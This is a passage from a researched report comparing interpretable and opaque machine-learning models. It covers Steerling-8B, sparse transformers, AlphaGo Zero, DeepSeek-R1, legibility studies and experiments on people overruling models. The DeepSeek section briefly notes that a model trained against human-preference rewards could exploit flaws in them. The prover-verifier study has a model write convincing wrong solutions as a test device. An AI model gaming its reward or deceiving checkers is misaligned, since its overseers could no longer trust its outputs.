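Neither comparison isolates the effect of interpretability on accuracy. The peers had more compute, which favours them, but some are also older and were trained on different text, which may favour Steerling-8B. Guide Labs also found that its training schedule hid too many tokens late in the run, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best, and that the training text contained too little mathematics and code. Another 150 billion tokens of training raised MMLU from about 30 to 46 per cent and GSM8K from 14 to 44. A second attempt with the same concept layer would probably do better, so these scores are weak evidence for either a large or a small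 accuracy penalty.

### What a reader of Steerling-8B can see

By the company's measure, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6 per cent of the size of the token scores in the base model, and the residual accounts for the rest. In the invented football example, the measure would be 90 per cent, although the labelled concepts supply only 65 per cent of the score. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones, so many of the concepts a reader finds may have no meaning chosen by people.

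The labels also mostly describe subject matter and style, which limits what they can explain. A concept such as "arithmetic" raises or lowers the scores of the tokens "42" and "43" in the same fixed proportion whatever the sum is. It can help explain why the model produced a number, but not why that number was right. The correct answer could come from the unlabelled concepts, the residual, or extra information leaking into the concept values, as happened in image models.

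Everything below the concept layer is an ordinary transformer. A reader can see that the model identified a passage as being about football, but not how it did so. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They report that their measures of interpretability improved with compute, including how well each concept's favoured words matched its name. These measures all concern the concept layer, so they cannot show whether the network underneath became easier or harder to follow. One of them also got worse when the company trained the model to follow instructions, with the measured overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts nearly doubling.

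If the labels are accurate, strengthening a concept should change the text to match. Guide Labs tried this on 72 concepts after the main training run, and roughly a third had no such effect at any strength. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to strengthened concepts. Afterwards, strengthening a concept scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, about the same as the 1.16 the earlier version scored when the prompt named the concept. The concepts can therefore influence the output in roughly the way their names suggest, but partly because the company trained the model to do this.

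Guide Labs has a commercial interest in finding that interpretability barely reduces performance, because it offers Steerling-8B through its own product. It has also released the model, so others can test these claims.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, to try to make the networks' inner workings readable. After each training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others and people have some chance of tracing what it does.

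The models learned from Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task well with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

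The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. Removing the few units in a circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on them.

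Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Their tests confirmed this, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a fault they had not yet observed is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than giving it a plausible label.

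The team also plotted loss against circuit size. For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduced both loss and circuit size. A larger sparse model can therefore match a smaller one in accuracy and still be easier to read, provided the extra size is acceptable.

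Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They also had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the bracket circuit was hard to isolate, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits the team studied closely, and the team had picked ones that looked simple.

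Later work supports the claim that these models are unusually readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

### The ParityTransformer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient design in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a step that processes each token separately. Their ParityTransformer places a bottleneck before the second step in every layer. The bottleneck rewrites each token's list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Unlike Steerling-8B, ParityTransformer has no residual at this point, so the second step receives only those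 features.

Storing and searching a separate dictionary for every layer would normally make such a model impractical. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each feature's direction from its serial number. Each entry in the direction is given a plus or minus sign depending on whether the number, written in binary, has an odd or even count of ones in certain positions. With 1,024 entries, the method can produce over a million directions that are all nearly at right angles to one another, so the features interfere little. The features acquire their meanings during training rather than by design, and people have to work out those meanings afterwards.

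Mack and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". Their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while an ordinary transformer of the same size reached 2.83 after only 3 billion. It also took at least 1.2 times as long to process each token. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as long overall as it does for an ordinary model.

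The design may need proportionally less extra training time as models get larger. For the two-level version, multiplying the extra tokens by the extra time per token gives a factor of about 14 at 205 million parameters and 8 at 1.3 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than Steerling-8B. The ordinary models also stopped early in training, while loss was still falling quickly, so the factor could differ for models trained to a much lower loss.

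The ParityTransformer scored slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart on two language tests. Mack and colleagues reasonably conclude that the bottleneck sets no obvious limit on ability, but the ParityTransformer had trained on more than six times as much text. With equal training, the ordinary model would have scored higher.

The interpretability results were mixed. Mack and colleagues compared the built-in features with those from sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method that extracts features from a finished network. On three known circuits, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer built-in features than autoencoder features. But in an automated test, short descriptions fit the autoencoder features better. The attention step also remains opaque, because a bottleneck there gave less interpretable results.

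### Untried or impossible

When the compute budget is fixed, a design that needs more compute ends up less accurate. On the curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary autoregressive models, cutting compute to an eighth raises the loss by about 13 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth raises it by about 32 per cent. These conversions are rough, since the other two teams used different data and designs, but they suggest that a company competing on accuracy would notice the extra compute the ParityTransformer needs and could not accept the amount that sparse weights need. Of the three designs, the one that needs the least extra compute leaves most of the network opaque.

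No leading public model is known to use any of these interpretable designs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, an April 2026 survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes the standard transformer as the predominant design among state-of-the-art models and its internal decisions as largely opaque. Companies do not publish every detail of their models, but one that had built an interpretable system would have good commercial reasons to advertise it.

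Some large models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out that standard versions divide the work to balance the load on the hardware, not to give each expert a subject that people would recognise. They also survey many designs that aim at readability, and find that most have been tested only at small or moderate scale. They list training cost and a possible loss of expressive power as open problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

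Interpretable language models have so far performed worse than black-box ones, but this record doesn't show that they must. Nobody has published an attempt to use concept layers in a model above 8 billion parameters. The most useful next experiment would be to train two models of at least that size on the same text, one with a concept layer and one without, along with a version of the concept-layer model that has no residual. If the gap stayed small even without the residual, there would be much stronger evidence that language models can be made interpretable with little loss of performance.

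The OpenAI team is more pessimistic about its own method. It considers a leading model with sparse weights infeasible, because such networks are unlikely ever to run as efficiently as ordinary ones. This objection applies to one design, and a more efficient design could avoid it. The team also raises the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, in which case no amount of compute would make them readable. Nobody has shown this to be true, and circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets are too simple to settle the question.

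## Systems trained with less human input

The language models in the last section lost accuracy or needed more computation because their designers added something for human readers. Other systems have improved when their designers removed human input, such as records of expert games, hand-built features or worked solutions. These systems are the best evidence for the view that a model does best when people interfere least, though most of that evidence concerns only one kind of interference, putting human knowledge into training. Whether people can understand what such a system has learned is a separate question, which researchers have tested in chess and mathematical reasoning.

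### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers on any one project have a roughly fixed amount of it, so building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve their results. This works at first, but the gains later level off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation for search or learning overtakes it.

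His examples cover several decades. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision changed in the same way once networks began to learn their own features.

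These cases are good evidence that writing down how experts think seldom keeps a program ahead for long. But Sutton chose them as illustrations and didn't count cases that went the other way. The chess programs of the 1990s also added search to human judgements of what makes a position good, rather than replacing those judgements. More computation helps most when a system can use it to generate more data to learn from. A computer can play more games of Go, but more computation could not have added families to the Fragile Families data.

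Sutton does not discuss whether people can read the resulting models. He comes closest when he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and recommends building in only the methods that can capture such complexity. A model that reproduced all of that complexity would be too long to read, but a lender only needs to predict default, and in the FICO competition a readable model did that about as well as the black boxes.

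The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he argues that people have moved their ingenuity to other parts of the system. Convolutional networks recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and label the data. Where designers leave something out, the network may fail to learn it. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this error, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

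Sutton concedes part of this, since he says that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain invariances built in. Brooks goes further and says that labelling a huge training set builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly does. He is only partly right, because a label records that a picture contains a stop sign but not how to recognise one, which is what people have struggled to write down.

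Brooks also objects to how much power computation uses, noting that self-driving cars need about 2,500 watts for computing and a human brain only 20. That is a reason to consider a system's total cost, as he recommends, but it doesn't show that a system that uses less power and has more built-in knowledge would be more accurate.

### AlphaGo Zero

Brooks's point about labels does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind's earlier programs had started by learning to predict human players' moves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

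AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and its recent history. It outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each training move, a tree search explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so its results can serve as training targets. For each position, training reduces

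(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, π is the probability the search gives to a move, and the sum runs over all moves.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search looks ahead and devotes 960 of its 1,600 simulations to it. In the opening, the training target π is each move's share of the simulations, so training pushes the network's probability for this move towards 60 per cent. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

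AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it after less than a day of training. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that learning from human examples can limit a system's performance, though the researchers did not go on to train the network by having it play against itself.

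AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-built features. The paper's Elo ratings, which work as they do on TabArena, help separate the causes of the improvement.

| Program | Used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
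| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master had already gained 1,119 of those points while using human games and features. If Master and Zero were otherwise equal, removing the human input accounts for the other 327 points, less than a quarter of the improvement. A 327-point lead is still large, equivalent to winning about 87 per cent of games.

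In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 rating points and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The ratings suggest that better engineering by people contributed more to the program's power than its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge", which Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit in *AlphaGo Zero*.

### What people still supplied

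Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. It had the complete rules, including which moves are legal, when a game ends and how to score it. Its network matched the grid of the board. Training also relied on the fact that a position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. People set the goal of winning, borrowed the network's design from image recognition, and designed the tree search. Without that search, the program's rating falls by 2,130 points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

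AlphaGo Zero's designers removed advice about good play. Earlier programs excluded moves that filled in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are usually terrible. AlphaGo Zero had to learn this in training. Advice of this kind can exclude a good move in an unusual position, whereas the symmetry of the board always holds, so building it in excludes only inconsistent evaluations. AlphaGo Zero therefore does not show that all human knowledge reduces accuracy.

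The rules gave the program a perfect simulator, which few practical prediction problems offer. It could try any move, see exactly what position followed, and learn for certain who had won. It played 29 million games in its longer training run. A bank has no rules from which to generate 29 million realistic borrowers, and it cannot make two different decisions on the same loan application and compare the results.

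The comparison also includes no readable model. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero both depend on large neural networks, so removing human games changed the source of the program's knowledge but did not make the program readable. AlphaGo Zero was in some ways easier to describe, since it had one network instead of two and no hand-built features. No known readable model plays Go at this level, which is some evidence that the task may require opacity, but the gains from self-play are not evidence for it.

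### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A system that learns without human input might develop ideas that no person could follow. AlphaGo Zero's play offered mixed evidence. It rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer new ones. It learned about ladders only late in training, though human beginners learn this type of capture early.

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

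They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal numbers. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for the direction with the smallest total size of entries, so that most are zero, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ holds the network's internal numbers for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ those for the matching position in a worse line. The concept is thus something that the preferred line has more of at every step. A reversed inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

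Many such directions are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because the network's representations of human games could describe them about as well as its representations of AlphaZero's own games.

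Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four of the remaining concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never received names or descriptions of the concepts. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and the smallest improvement was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

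In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis.

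Other ideas did not transfer. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the concept of gaining space even if it means giving up material. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle, rejecting AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could try to keep the extra material.

After studying, the grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since the spread of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, but its cause is less certain. The study had no control group of grandmasters who learned from unrelated AlphaZero games, and seeing the solutions may have prompted the players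 to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of what a system discovers on its own, but it is not evidence that AlphaZero is interpretable. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, and nobody wrote down a rule that they or a computer could apply. Even after the lesson, they missed AlphaZero's move in more than half the puzzles, and the puzzles tested only the small share of concepts that had passed the filters.

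### Reasoning without worked solutions

Some language models write out their reasoning before answering, which might seem to avoid this difficulty. Developers often train them on worked solutions by people. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such examples would limit a model, partly because people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider their work. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without human solutions.

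For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but ignored the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to the others:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones.

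On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches, though this stage of training included no examples of these behaviours. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

DeepSeek still depended on human input. It started from a language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that the model learned from this material to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. People also wrote the problems and supplied correct answers or tests for them.

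To make the reasoning more readable, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the original language model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these were R1-Zero's solutions, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then applied a round of reinforcement learning, adding a reward equal to the share of the model's words that were in the intended language. Further rounds used more examples and rewards for helpfulness and safety.

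| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

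AIME accuracy fell by 19 percentage points after training on the first readable examples, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The final model recovered this loss and did much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions. It still scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics competition and 4 points lower on the science questions. The two models differ in too many ways for these figures to show the effect of readability alone. Human input evidently helped on some tasks and may have harmed performance on others.

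DeepSeek also tested the language reward separately and found that it caused a "slight degradation" in performance. This is the most direct evidence here that making reasoning easier for people to read can reduce accuracy. The company accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning in one language. However, the reward measures only a small part of readability, since a solution written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

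R1-Zero's method also depends on a reliable way to check answers. An automated checker can verify a sum or test a program, but it can't reliably judge an essay. For tasks without such a check, DeepSeek used human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. With longer training against a model of human preferences, R1 could learn to exploit flaws in that model. Less human input may therefore lead to worse outputs when nobody can state the goal precisely.

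### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that others could check. A strong model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a weaker one learned to judge whether they were correct. The researchers sometimes had the strong model write a convincing wrong solution, so the weaker one had to learn to spot subtle errors. This training made solutions easier to check, but the strong model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a difference the researchers called a "legibility tax".

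That tax applies to a model's written solutions. A person may be able to check every line of a solution without knowing how the network produced it. Neither Kirchner's solutions nor DeepSeek-R1's tidier reasoning made the network itself interpretable, so the tax is not an accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a black box.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in 12 existing open models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning about mathematics, science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut off correct solutions at many points, gave the beginnings to two small language models and recorded how often those models could finish the problem. A solution scores well if even its early parts help the small models.

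More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning. The rank correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, with 81 per cent of answers correct, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for helpfulness.

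The pattern is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper's overall ranks for the 12 models imply a correlation of only about −0.17. With so few models, even −0.39 could easily arise by chance. The published confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from the choice of models.

Reasoning that helped the small models made some errors easier to catch. Roytburg and colleagues asked a small model to identify wrong solutions to mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed. Its F1 score was 0.80 for Kimi-K2's solutions and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, more helpful reasoning did not make errors easier to catch once they controlled for length, probably because the small model lacked the facts it needed.

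No people took part in these tests, and what helps a small language model may not help a person. Longer reasoning tended to score higher, and one of the most helpful models used 5,716 tokens on average, which few people would want to read. Roytburg and colleagues also note that developers train these models mostly for correct answers, not legibility. The study therefore cannot show how much accuracy a model would lose if developers trained it for both.

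### Readable outputs from opaque processes

People can sometimes fully understand an opaque model's output without understanding the model. For example, if a language model writes a proof of a mathematical theorem, a reader can check whether each step follows from the ones before without knowing how the model found the argument. Mathematicians could also simplify or extend the proof.

A proof is unusual because a reader can check it from the text alone. A borrower's risk score of 0.35 doesn't include enough information for that, and even a later default wouldn't show whether 0.35 was the right estimate. But an opaque search can still produce a readable model. FasterRisk, for example, tries thousands of combinations that nobody follows and returns a seven-line scorecard. A lender can read every rule in the scorecard and test it on held-out borrowers without following the search.

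## Experiments with people who use model outputs

A lender who can read every rule in a scorecard can also disagree with it. In lending, medicine and bail, a model's output often goes to a person who may ignore it, so the accuracy of the final decision depends on both of them. For yes-or-no predictions,

final correct = model correct + errors corrected − correct outputs spoiled.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and its user overrules it in 20. If the user corrects 7 errors and replaces 13 correct outputs with wrong ones, the final decisions are right in only 74 cases. If the user corrects 12 errors and replaces 8 correct outputs, the final decisions are right in 84. Seeing the model's logic could change how often people overrule it and how well they choose the cases. An opaque model might therefore lead to better decisions than an equally accurate interpretable one because people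 overrule it less often.

### Formulas and expert judgement

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) write in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that the gap has widened since then as models have improved.

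Many of the early formulas were short enough to work out by hand. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even a formula that gives every input the same weight often beats expert judgement. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert may not.

This is strong evidence for limiting human discretion in many kinds of prediction, but it is no evidence for opacity, because the experts could have read most of the formulas that beat them.

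### Combining people and AI

In more recent experiments, people usually see a model's output and then make their own decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person, and to increase it when the person alone was better.

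In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on this review and reports that help from a highly accurate AI usually improves people's decisions, but not to the level the AI reaches alone. The examples include radiology, baggage screening, face matching and spotting fake reviews. The article's suggested explanation is that people underestimate how good the AI is and want to contribute something of their own, especially when they are responsible for the outcome. In older research, pilots and radiologists made the opposite mistake and followed faulty advice.

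Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied how radiologists revise their judgments after seeing an AI's prediction. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI have examined the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

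People may not know whether to trust a model or their own judgment. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to make predictions with the help of a risk assessment. The participants could not judge the assessment's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the assessment to match its performance.

These results are about people's discretion to overrule a model. They would favour opaque models only if hiding a model's logic made people overrule it less often or more wisely.

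### Stock allocation at a fashion company

The best-known evidence that hiding a model's logic can improve users' decisions comes from a field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The experiment took place at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales.

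For half of the decisions, the allocators got recommendations from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. In an invented example, a store sold 10 bags last week, 8 the week before and 15 the week before that. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 5 + 2.4 + 3 = 10.4 bags. For the other half, they got recommendations from a machine learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of data and also took account of promotions and holidays. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

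The allocators accepted more of the uninterpretable model's recommendations, and their decisions turned out better. Brown does not give the acceptance rates or the size of the improvement.

The uninterpretable model had more information, so it might have led to better results simply by being more accurate. DeStefano and colleagues addressed this by looking at situations in which the two models performed about equally well. Even there, overruling the interpretable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and less revenue. When two models are equally accurate, results can still differ because people accept one more often than the other. Suppose both models give the best quantity in 80 per cent of cases, and the allocators' own choices are best in 60 per cent of the cases they overrule. If they overrule one model in 10 per cent of cases and the other in 30 per cent, and the overruled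 cases are no harder than the rest, the final decisions are best 78 per cent of the time with the first model and 74 per cent with the second.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of whom made these decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators looked for a reason and often made up a story about how the sales figures had led to it. They overruled the recommendation because they believed they understood the problem. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. The allocators could not question the machine learning model in the same way.

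The interviews also revealed a second cause. The allocators knew that respected peers had helped to develop and test the uninterpretable model, and this reassured them when they were uncertain. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and opacity. The experiment cannot show how much opacity alone would have raised acceptance, and a company could also involve its staff in building a readable model.

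The allocators had some reason for their distrust. An average of three weeks' sales doesn't account for a coming holiday, and somebody who knows about the holiday should send more stock. But if most overrides had been made for reasons like this, they should have increased sales. The study is good evidence that people can misuse a readable model, although it comes from one company and remains a working paper.

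Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

### Predicting apartment prices

Tapestry's two algorithms differed in their data, their complexity and who had helped to build them, as well as in whether people could read them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed these differences by giving everyone the same predictions and changing only how they presented the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

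In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw the output of a linear model that used either two of the facts or all eight, either with or without its weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models predicted the same rounded price.

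Participants practised on ten apartments and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed their model's predictions better than any other group with a model. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments all four groups with a model made larger errors than the model did. They still did better than the group without a model.

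The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people noticed the model's mistakes. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers had invented one of the two apartments, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

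The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates departed from the model's, but those who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating its actual price. People without a model did best on this apartment.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. The third asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before they saw a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then measure the weight of advice,

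|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. By this measure, the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box influenced people about equally. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

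Perhaps people noticed the odd apartments more easily when they looked at the facts before seeing a table of weights. The fourth experiment tested this idea by warning some participants that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse when the model was wrong, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned. This suggests the weights distracted people from the apartment, a problem better design can reduce. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Bell and colleagues also suggested that extra information may have overloaded their participants.

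The experiments isolate the effect of seeing a model's weights much better than the Tapestry study does, but the participants were online workers who received a flat fee and had little time to learn the model. An appraiser who had used it for a year might know that it overvalues bathrooms. Tapestry's allocators overruled a readable model too often, while people estimating apartment prices corrected a readable model too little when it was badly wrong. Together, the two studies give little support to the idea that seeing a model's logic generally leads to more overrides.

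### Reading EEGs with an interpretable model

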